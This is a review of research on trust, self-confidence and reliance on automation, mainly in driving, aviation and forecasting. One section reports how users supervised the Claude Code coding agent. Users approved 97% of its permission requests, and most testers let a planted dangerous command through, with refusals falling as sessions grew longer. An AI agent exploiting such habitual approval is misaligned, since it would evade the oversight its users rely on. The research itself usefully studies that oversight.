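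Everyday driving does little to correct such opinions, because serious errors are rare. Suppose the driver in the worked example makes 300 trips a year. If she makes a serious error on 2 trips in 1,000, she has a 55% chance of a year without one. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 74%. Because an error-free year is likely at either rate, she can learn little from it about how often she errs. Drivers can also fail to notice their performance getting worse. In a study by Horrey and colleagues that Patton cites, drivers did significantly worse when they had a second task, but rated the combination no harder than driving alone.

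Drivers who are very confident in their own skill hold a self-driving car to a higher standard. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* describes a car that is 10% safer than the average driver. An average driver would be safer in this car, but a much better driver would not. Someone who believes that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like her expects to cause 34 accidents for every 100 that average drivers cause, while the car would cause 90. Given that belief, it is reasonable for her to refuse the car, even if the belief is false.

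In the first survey by Shariff and colleagues, only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who thought they were safer drivers demanded more safety. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most US drivers in an online sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they considered their own driving before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. This standard is stricter than weighing safety against effort, which would lead a driver to accept a car slightly less safe than herself if it saved her enough effort.

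One reason for the extra strictness may be algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. In a third study with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues asked some how safe a self-driving car would have to be for them to ride in it, and asked others the same about a human ride-sharing driver. On average, people wanted the self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but the human driver to be safer than only 68%. Not everyone showed this aversion. In the second survey, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked last for safety, while only one would have accepted a human driver who ranked last.

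The third study also tested whether self-confidence causes the demand for safety. The researchers told half the participants about the better-than-average effect. On average, these participants rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% for the other half. They also accepted human drivers who were less safe, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall significantly. As in the worked example, correcting people's opinion of themselves was not enough to change their opinion of the machine. Some of the link between self-confidence and safety demands in the surveys may therefore not be directly causal.

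Respondents were answering about hypothetical rides, and the third study took place in May 2018, when few people had ridden in a driverless car. Shariff and colleagues mention stories of passengers who quickly became comfortable in one, and then perhaps too trusting. The surveys concerned cars that do all the driving. A driver who tries lane centring can override it at once, so she might accept a lower standard.

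### Models of reliance over time

The cost comparison treats each decision as new, but people tend to continue with whatever they are doing. Gao and Lee built this inertia into a model based on decision field theory, which describes how a preference builds up until it is strong enough to produce a choice. In their model, a person has a belief about how capable the automation is and another about how capable she is herself. Trust moves gradually towards the belief about the automation:

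new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief + random noise

The same equation gives her self-confidence, using her belief about herself. The parameter s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new information gets. Her preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence. She switches to automatic control when this preference rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when it drops below −θ. Between the two, she stays in her current mode.

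In this example, there is no noise, the driver always sees how capable the feature is, and her self-confidence stays at 0.5. s is 0.5 and θ is 0.27, the values Gao and Lee used. The feature's capability is usually 0.9 but drops to 0.1 for three trips.

| Trip | Feature's capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Choice after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Automatic |
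| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.23 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.31 | Automatic |

After trip 2, she keeps using the faulty feature although she trusts it less than herself. She then keeps steering herself after trip 5, even though she now trusts the feature more. A researcher who saw only those two moments would conclude that trust reduces use. Inertia can weaken the relation between trust and use even when a person's choices depend entirely on trust and self-confidence.

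A driver steering a real car herself would not see the repair on trips 4 to 6. In the model, her beliefs then drift slowly back towards what she believed at the start. At one setting that fitted the data well, the drift closes 2% of the gap at each step. Her distrust can therefore fade without new evidence if her first impression was good, whereas under the simple updating rule it stays fixed once she stops using the feature. When Gao and Lee simulated a fault and its repair, operators returned to the automation sooner if they could observe it while working by hand. This fits Lee and See's explanation of why trust sometimes recovers only partly.

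Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated juice pasteurisation plant, in which faults of increasing size affected either automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how reliance was distributed among the operators, depending on the condition. In one condition, removing the threshold reduced the fit from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth. The fit fell to 4% when the threshold was so high that they never switched. Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted these same data, so the percentages do not show how well it would predict new people's choices.

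Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tried to predict individual drivers. Their model, published in December 2025, has one input, the complexity of the road, which is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. It tracks trust, perceived risk and mental workload, updating each one every second. For trust, the equation is

T(k + 1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c

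where T(k) is trust at second k and d(k) is the road's complexity. The number a sets how much of the present trust carries over, b is the effect of a construction zone, and c produces a steady drift. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form with their own numbers. The driver uses the automation if her trust is above one threshold, her perceived risk is below another, or her workload is above a third. Three numbers for each equation and three thresholds make 12 parameters, fitted separately to each driver.

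Because any one condition is enough, a driver with little trust may still use the automation when she is overloaded, like the tired driver in the earlier comparison. In the fitted models, trust fell on average in construction zones and perceived risk rose, which favours manual control, but workload also rose, which favours automation.

Jeevanandam and Jain tested the model on 16 people aged 19 to 31 in a driving simulator. They described the car as Level 3, but told participants to pay attention and be ready to take over to avoid accidents, which is closer to Level 2. The automation never failed, though participants did not know this. Participants could turn it on and off freely, and rated their trust, perceived risk and workload at intersections. Trust or perceived risk drove most of the predicted changes in use. Workload mattered for only one person, perhaps because nobody had a second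 task. Trust typically changed most slowly and perceived risk fastest.

When the model was fitted to a whole drive, its accuracy in matching whether the automation was on or off exceeded 80% for 13 of the 16 people, but for three of those 13 it predicted no changes. In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain took seven people whose drives the model had fitted well, estimated the parameters from the first half of each drive, and predicted the second half. Accuracy exceeded 80% for four people, including one whose three takeovers the model predicted correctly, but was only 67%, 41% and 36% for the others.

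The model leaves out self-confidence and uses the same equations for trust, risk and workload whether the automation is on or off, so it cannot reproduce the loop by which distrust sustains itself. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax the assumption that the equations stay the same. They hope a car could eventually use such estimates to adapt to its driver, for example by giving someone with very high trust more warning before she has to take over.

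## How well trust predicts use

In most models of reliance, trust has a large influence on whether a person uses a machine. Some researchers even measure trust by counting how often people follow the automation's advice. That works only if people who trust a machine more also use it more. Patton reviewed the evidence in a 2023 dissertation and found that trust and use were weakly related, as did Patton and Wickens (2024) in a later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*.

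### The average correlation

Patton looked for peer-reviewed articles that reported both people's stated trust in some automation and their recorded use of it. Both turning the automation on and agreeing with its advice counted as use. The mean correlation between stated trust and use was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variance in use. At that correlation, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants would be the heavier user about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and use were unrelated.

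The individual correlations ranged from −0.23, among 18 people in a study by Lee and Moray, to 0.71, among six people in an experiment by Muir and Moray. With only six people, a result of 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation and concluded that trust ratings could help predict when operators would use automation, but Patton also lists a correlation of −0.16 from the same paper. Leaving out the small groups of 6 and 18 people raises the average correlation only slightly, to 0.18, and narrows the range to between −0.22 and 0.47.

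The average has other weaknesses. Several of the 25 correlations behind it come from the same participants. Wiczorek and Meyer reported the size of a significant correlation but not of a nonsignificant one, and omissions like this push the average up. Some of the variation is probably real, however. In Chien and colleagues' data from 360 people, the correlation was 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more. Hoff and Bashir, cited by Patton, suggest that trust and use are less closely related when people cannot judge how much the automation helps them or have little freedom to decide.

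### Differences between people and changes in one person

All these correlations, like those from Patton's own experiments, compare different people, so they can miss the effect of a change in one driver's trust. In the hypothetical example below, three drivers rate their trust out of 100 before and after the feature develops a fault.

| Driver | Trust before | Use before | Trust after | Use after |
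|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 50% of trips | 20 | 20% of trips |
| Second | 50 | 80% of trips | 30 | 50% of trips |
| Third | 60 | 50% of trips | 40 | 20% of trips |

Across the three drivers, the correlation between trust and use is zero both before and after the fault. The second driver uses the feature most because she has a long commute, though her trust is only moderate. Yet each driver's trust fell by 20 points and her use by 30 percentage points. The strong relation between trust and use would therefore appear only if the same drivers were followed over time.

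Even a strong relation between trust and use within one person would not prove that trust causes use. The fault might have lowered the drivers' trust, but they might have switched the feature off only because they were tired of correcting it. Use may also affect trust. Patton cites an early argument by Sheridan that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to be able to trust them.

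### The Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a computer simulation, in which they had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor systems at the same time. They could turn on automation for any of these tasks at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped too low. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

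Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in a 12-item trust checklist. Those who were generally more trusting of automation gave higher ratings on the checklist. But neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts. The automation's reliability did not predict use either.

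How often aviators turned on the automation unprompted depended heavily on the task. They did so in 59 of the 68 trials for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Ranes and colleagues point out that resource management and tracking need continuous attention, which makes them natural tasks to hand over. Higher workload predicted that aviators would follow a prompt. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not. Using the automation improved their scores by about one point for every additional 10% of the time it was on, but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept checking what it did.

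A study this small could easily miss a weak effect of trust. With 17 people, a correlation between disposition and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 would require roughly 350 people. Repeating the trust checklist over four trials helps somewhat, but the result still doesn't rule out an effect of trust. It does suggest that task and workload mattered more, since their effects were clear in the same small group.

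The trust ratings were also less specific than the behaviour. Aviators completed one checklist per trial but could choose from four automated functions. Someone who trusted the tracking automation and distrusted the communications automation might have given a middling rating, which would have predicted neither choice.

### Watching the automation

Two drivers may both leave lane centring on for a whole journey but trust it to very different degrees, with one watching it closely and the other barely looking at the road. Patton therefore analysed monitoring separately and found that people who trusted automation more tended to watch it less. The mean correlation was −0.14, or −0.31 without a study by Pak and colleagues in which participants had to click to get more information. Patton considered this a different kind of behaviour because clicking and then interpreting the information takes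 more effort than a glance.

Trust and monitoring have an average correlation of −0.31, so trust accounts for almost 10% of the variance in monitoring. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, because the average comes from just three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from Muir and Moray's six operators. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three further experiments and also found that people who trusted the automation more looked at it less often. But this held only for trust based on the automation's performance, not for trust based on how it worked or what its designers meant it for.

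People can also look away because they are busy. In a study by Zhang and Yang that Patton reviewed, people spent less time looking at the automated task when they had more to do, although their trust stayed the same. Karpinsky and colleagues found that people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust fell. A driver dealing with quarrelling children may watch lane centring less than usual without trusting it more.

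### How much capability matters

The automation's capability has a clearer effect on use. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, with an imperfect automated aid for one of them. The aid raised an alarm when it detected a problem and otherwise stayed silent. People could follow it without checking, check for themselves, or ignore it. The table shows how their behaviour changed, on average, when the aid was right 10 percentage points more often.

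| Behaviour | What became more accurate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Following an alarm without checking | Alarms | +7.4 |
| Accepting silence without checking | Silences | +8.9 |
| Following the aid without checking, where studies did not separate alarms from silences | All its advice | +5.7 |
| Checking an alarm | Alarms | −5.2 |
| Checking a silence | Silences | −9.0 |

People became more likely to follow an alarm blindly than to check it once about 70% of alarms were correct. For silences, the figure was about 60%. These thresholds are rough because only three studies provided figures for checking alarms and two for checking silences. Schuler also treated differences in age, workload and expectations as random noise, and the aids only gave advice, so the results may not carry over to a machine that steers a car.

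Schuler's slope of 0.74 for alarms and Patton's correlation of 0.15 measure different things. A slope shows how much average behaviour changes, while a correlation shows how closely two measures go together across individuals. Schuler also used group averages, which hide most of the differences between people. Comparing the two figures directly therefore doesn't show that capability matters five times as much as trust.

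Patton and Wickens found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A manufacturer that improves its lane centring might therefore see a large rise in trust on its customer surveys but a much smaller rise in use.

This helps explain how trust and use can both rise and fall with a machine's capability and still be only weakly correlated. When everyone in an experiment works with the same machine, its capability cannot explain why one person trusts it more than another. Those differences in trust may come from disposition or how people use a rating scale, while differences in use may come from workload, habit or self-confidence.

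The aviators seem to be an exception, since they used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Schuler's slope for advice of all kinds would predict a difference in use of about 11 percentage points. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators found both levels good enough. The five-minute trials may also have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability, and 17 people may have been too few to reveal a difference in use.

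### Whether trust carries the effect of errors

If errors reduce trust and reduced trust leads to less use, then trust is a mediator, a step through which the machine's errors affect behaviour. Researchers can estimate how much of the effect passes through trust. Suppose more false alarms lower a driver's trust in her collision warning by 10 points and, at any given rate of false alarms, each point of trust makes her respond to an extra 0.5% of alarms. The loss of trust then accounts for a fall of 10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points in her response rate. If the rate falls by 20 percentage points in total, the other 15 must have another explanation.

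Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested for mediation with 88 people who did a flight task while a second system signalled problems. This second system was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. False alarms affected how people responded to alarms but not what they did when the system was silent, while misses affected what they did during silence but not how they responded to alarms.

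Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on responses to alarms. For misses, the evidence favoured the conclusion that trust was not a mediator. A driver whose blind-spot warning has missed a car may learn to look over her shoulder when the warning is silent, regardless of how she would rate her trust in it.

Chancey and colleagues found that some effects operated through trust only among participants assigned to a high-risk condition. This fits Lee and See's definition, under which trust matters when a person is vulnerable. Experiments with little at stake may therefore understate how much trust affects use on real roads.

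These studies do not establish that trust causes the change in behaviour. Researchers set the machine's error rate but only measured trust, so something that accompanies trust, such as a person's estimate of how often an alarm is correct, might cause the change instead. In an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response*, Chancey (2013) concluded that other mediators might predict responses better and advised caution about treating trust as the main one. A stronger test would change people's trust without changing the machine.

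### What trust questionnaires measure

The correlation may also be weak because researchers measure trust badly. Patton cites a review by Kohn and colleagues that found more than 30 measures of trust, including questionnaires, heart rate, eye movements and behaviour. Measuring trust by behaviour would make it circular to ask whether trust predicts use.

Random errors in questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. The standard formula is

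observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of use measure)

Consistency runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a measure without random error. If both measures had a consistency of 0.7, which researchers often accept, a true correlation of about 0.21 would appear as 0.15. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.15, both would need a consistency of only 0.3. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to make a strong correlation look this weak.

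The questionnaires may also consistently measure the wrong thing, which would be a more serious problem. Even a person who answers carefully can rate her trust in the whole system when her decision concerned only one function of it. Her rating at the end of an experiment also may not reflect how she felt ten minutes earlier, when she switched the automation off.

Many researchers measure use by how often people agree with an aid, but Schuler points out that people who can see the correct answer themselves will agree with a good aid because it is right. Two such people may agree with it equally often even if only one trusts it, which would weaken the correlation between trust and measured use.

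*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to measure trust, use and capability on directly comparable scales. Participants sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work, from none to all, to a robot called Otto. This could reveal partial changes in use that an on-off choice would hide. Otto always sorts correctly but manages only 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. After every 20 pieces, participants report how much they trust Otto and their own ability. The researchers planned to recruit about 100 people and had not reported results when they published the design in November 2025.

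### Granting autonomy to a coding agent

Records from commercial software cover far more people than laboratory experiments, but they usually contain no trust ratings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, which can edit files and run commands. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically.

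People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust", but it inferred that trust from behaviour and did not ask users. It suggests that experienced users moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. If so, they kept supervising the agent while letting it do more.

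Users may interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. They did so most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Users who approve every action can also stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks, which would require more human input.

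The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. New users began with manual approval, so some of the increase may reflect people finally changing a setting they had never liked. Self-selection could also raise the rate. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the agent and everyone else stays, the rate rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has switched to automatic approval.

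The agent also became more capable. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have left it alone more because it needed less help. Outside the company, however, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes to suggest that better models were not the only cause.

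Manual approval is an equally poor measure of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks more like habit than a fresh judgement about each command.

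On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made a new mode the default on several subscription plans for users who had not chosen a different setting. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Someone who leaves the default on may trust the agent, or may never have thought about the setting.

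## Experiments that change reliance while the machine stays the same

Anthropic's records cannot separate growing trust in the coding agent from improvements in the agent, because both may have happened over the same months. Experimenters can separate them by keeping a machine's performance the same and changing only what people see of it, hear about it or can do with it. If they assign people to these conditions at random and one group uses the machine more, the machine's capability cannot be the reason.

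An experiment that changes how much people use a machine without changing the machine shows that something besides capability affects use, but that something may not be trust. Someone who watches a machine fail learns something true about it, and may be right to use it less. To interpret the result, we need to know whether the researchers measured trust as well as use, and whether people's decisions got better or worse.

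### Seeing a machine make mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The researchers measured both trust in the aid and reliance on it. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err.

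Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" and tested one cause of it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In three of their five experiments, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done on their course. In the other two, they forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. In four of the experiments, some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the true answers, some saw how well a human forecaster did, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus.

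Choosing the model was always the better choice, because human forecasts had more error than the model's, by 15% to 29% in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% in forecasts about airline passengers. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. Yet in all four experiments, people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. Seeing the model do worse than a person doesn't explain this, since 83% of those who saw both forecasters across the five experiments saw the model do better.

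Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5, which is close to a rating of trust. The table compares participants who had seen a forecaster perform with those who had not.

| Forecasts | Human forecaster | Participants | Drop in confidence in the model | Drop in confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | The participant | 361 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Airline passengers | The participant | 410 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
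| Airline passengers, repeated | The participant | 1,036 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Students | Another person | 354 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The drop for the model was statistically significant in every experiment, but the drop for the human was significant only in the last one, where participants were judging someone else. Participants may therefore have seemed harsh towards the model partly because they were lenient towards themselves.

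Lower confidence in the model accounted for only part of the change in choices. Among people who reported the same relative confidence in the two forecasters, those who had seen the model perform tended to choose it less. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. But participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

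Losing confidence in the model was partly reasonable. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, though it could get only about 6 right. Those who had seen both expected 16, which was closer to the truth. But participants' bonuses depended on the size of the error, and those who had seen both forecasters underestimated the model's advantage on that measure by more. The model's forecasts were about four ranks closer to the correct ranking than participants' own. Participants who had seen neither forecaster expected an advantage of 3.0 ranks, while those who had seen both expected 1.8.

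The remaining experiment changed self-confidence instead. All 206 participants saw both forecasters, but some could earn a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. Participants with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were about as confident in it as the others were (2.84 against 2.73), but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). This supports Lee and Moray's idea that people compare the machine with themselves. The easier target also made participants' decisions worse, because the model still forecast more accurately than they did.

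### A different label and a false rumour

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan changed only the label, by letting some operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant believe that the automatic controller was another person. *The dynamics of trust* (2000) reports that trust and delegation were less closely related under the human label. The label contained no information about how well the controller worked, so it gave operators no basis for better decisions.

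Operators' trust in the pump fell quickly under either label, whereas the forecasters judged the model more harshly than themselves. But the operators saw the same controller make the same errors under both labels, while the forecasters saw a human and a model make different errors. The operators were also judging a supposed partner rather than themselves, and when the forecasters judged another person, their confidence in that person fell too.

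A rumour can change how people rely on a machine even when the machine behaves as before. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, people responded faster to alarms after hearing a misleading rumour that made false alarms seem rarer. Lee and See describe this as an effect on responses, not on stated trust, so the rumour may have changed only what people expected of the next alarm.

People who respond faster to alarms do not necessarily make better decisions. Suppose a quarter of alarms are genuine, and a person loses 1 point for responding to any alarm and 3 points for ignoring a genuine one. Over 100 alarms, she loses 100 points if she responds to them all and 75 if she ignores them all. If she hears a rumour that half are genuine, she will expect to lose 150 points by ignoring them, so she will respond and lose 25 points more than if she had ignored them. If she instead loses 10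 points for ignoring a genuine alarm, she should respond to them all. The rumour would then help her only if past false alarms had convinced her that fewer than one in ten was genuine, because otherwise she would respond anyway.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

In the camouflage studies, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the trust. Explaining an error can make it look like a special case, whether the aid errs often or rarely. A student who learns that shadows confuse the aid, for example, still doesn't know how many slides have confusing shadows. To improve her decisions, the explanation would have to help her recognise the slides on which to ignore the aid.

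An inaccurate explanation can have the opposite effect. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a simulated driving study in which 232 people judged a self-driving car that explained its actions, sometimes wrongly. When the explanations contained errors, people felt less comfortable relying on the car and more inclined to take control themselves. They also rated its driving ability lower, although the driving was the same. This resembles the pasteurisation experiments, in which a faulty display reduced trust in a pump's control.

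The study measured confidence and stated preferences, so it does not show how often people would take over on the road. Their reaction was reasonable, because a passenger who hears the car give the wrong reason for braking has some evidence that it has misread the road. The car's driving in this study, however, did not support that worry. People were also more willing to rely on the car when driving was difficult, and less willing when they thought more harm could result. Difficulty may lower a person's confidence in her own driving, while possible harm makes the car's mistakes more serious.

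A car can also show its driver how certain its detections are. Driving studies of such displays have found different effects on trust, according to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026). In one, a simple symbol with human features raised trust and awareness of the situation. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars lowered trust, and drivers took control sooner. In a third, overlaying what the car had recognised on the road scene improved awareness without changing trust.

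One difference between these studies is the form of the display. Abstract bars may hide where the uncertainty comes from, while an overlay shows which part of the scene the car has recognised. A display can lower trust and still be working well. If the bars drop when the car has trouble detecting the lane markings, a driver who trusts the car less and takes over early is responding sensibly. A display should be judged by whether trust falls at the right moments, which an average rating over the whole drive cannot show.

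Displays can also influence people outside the car. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a self-driving car showed pedestrians its decision to give way and its level of confidence in that decision. Pedestrians viewed the car more positively when the displayed confidence was higher, and they preferred this explicit display to a car that expressed uncertainty through its movement. An overconfident display could presumably make just as good an impression, so the display would help pedestrians decide when to cross only if the confidence shown matched how often the car gave way.

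### Letting people adjust the machine's output

In the experiments so far, people had to accept or reject the machine's output as it was. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let some participants change the output slightly. Participants forecast the percentile of real high-school students on a maths test. They all knew that a statistical model would be off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most had to choose between its forecasts and their own.

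In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% of those who could not alter the model's forecasts chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed in order to choose the model.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
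|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

A small amount of control over the model's forecasts worked about as well as a larger amount, and people did not use all the control they had. Those with some control made smaller errors and earned more money than those with none, because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved its forecasts. In a third experiment, people who had to use the forecasts unaltered made smaller errors in the first round than people who could alter them freely.

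Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in the model. In the first two experiments, confidence did not differ notably between the groups, even though the share of people choosing the model more than doubled in the first experiment. This is some of the clearest evidence that reliance can change without a matching change in trust. But participants gave these ratings at the end, so a brief difference at the moment of choice could have disappeared by then.

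The third experiment, with 818 people, found that control could affect later choices and confidence. After one round of forecasts and feedback, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without adjustments in the second round, compared with 12% of those who had started without any control. After the second round, the people who had started with control were also more confident in the model relative to themselves. However, the people who had started without control had not made their own forecasts in the first round, so they chose without having seen how badly they would have done.

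People in the second round could also choose how to work. Those who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, those who adjusted freely by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5. Because people chose their own method, these groups may have differed in skill. But people offered the limited option also did better overall than people offered the unlimited one, which suggests that the limit itself helped.

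People want control over forecasts made by other people as well as by machines. In a study with 2,014 people, the chance to make small changes raised use of an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and use of another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Participants chose the algorithm more often than the person, whether or not they could make changes.

A tight limit would suit driving less well. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve forecasts when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. A driver who sees a worker step into the road may have such information, and she needs to be able to override the steering completely. A closer parallel to the experiments would be lane centring that let her move the car slightly within its lane without switching the feature off. The forecasting results give some reason to expect more drivers would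 then leave it on, but a forecaster has time to think and risks only a small bonus.

### Practice and risk in driving simulators

Practice can change reliance too. In Patton's simulated warehouse, students who first worked by hand were more likely to use the aid later, although it was equally reliable for everyone. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studied practice in cars. In that study, 45 people drove the same simulated city commute five times, with breaks of one or two days. The car steered and controlled its speed while the driver supervised. Trust rose slightly with use.

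People lost confidence in the forecasting model after seeing it perform, whereas drivers gained confidence in the car with practice. One likely reason is that a forecast of a student's percentile is almost always visibly wrong, while a driver sees no error when the car stays in its lane. More trust was not necessarily better for these drivers, since they still had to watch the road. Nkusi and colleagues note that earlier studies found less vigilance after repeated use of driver assistance.

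Reliance also depends on how serious the consequences of a failure could be. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study published in December 2025, drivers could watch videos on a tablet while the car kept its lane and speed. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during each drive, and the automation failed only in the third drive. Higher risk lowered trust and led drivers to take manual control more often.

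According to the comparison set out earlier, greater risk should reduce use without reducing trust, because it makes an error more harmful but doesn't change how often drivers expect one. However, these drivers also reported less trust. They may have thought that the automation was more likely to fail in risky conditions, or their ratings may have reflected how vulnerable they felt. The second explanation fits Lee and See's definition, which makes vulnerability part of trust, but it also means that a trust rating is not purely an estimate of a machine's capability.

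### When people prefer a machine and when they prefer a person

Some experiments have found that people are averse to algorithms, and others that people prefer them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It tested the idea that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and see no need to tailor the task to the individual. According to MIT Sloan, raters scored each task on both points, and predicting a product's sales is one task for which people tend to prefer AI.

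The meta-analysis uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People preferred AI by 0.27 when a task met both conditions, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. In a simple experiment with two groups, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen person judging the AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person judging the human about 58% of the time. A d of 0.50 in favour of humans means the human would get the higher rating about 64% of the time.

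Seeing AI as capable was therefore not enough to make people prefer it. In one analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people preferred humans by 0.36 for tasks where they saw AI as capable but that seemed to need personal treatment. Results also varied widely among similar tasks. When AI seemed capable and the task did not seem to need personal treatment, about four in five new results would be expected to fall between a preference for humans of 0.26 and a preference for AI of 0.66.

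People's reliance on a machine seems to depend on what they have seen it do as well as on the kind of task. In the student forecasts, participants thought they were better than the model at treating each case individually. They did not think so about the airline forecasts, but seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. The need for personal treatment therefore cannot explain all of the results on seeing errors.

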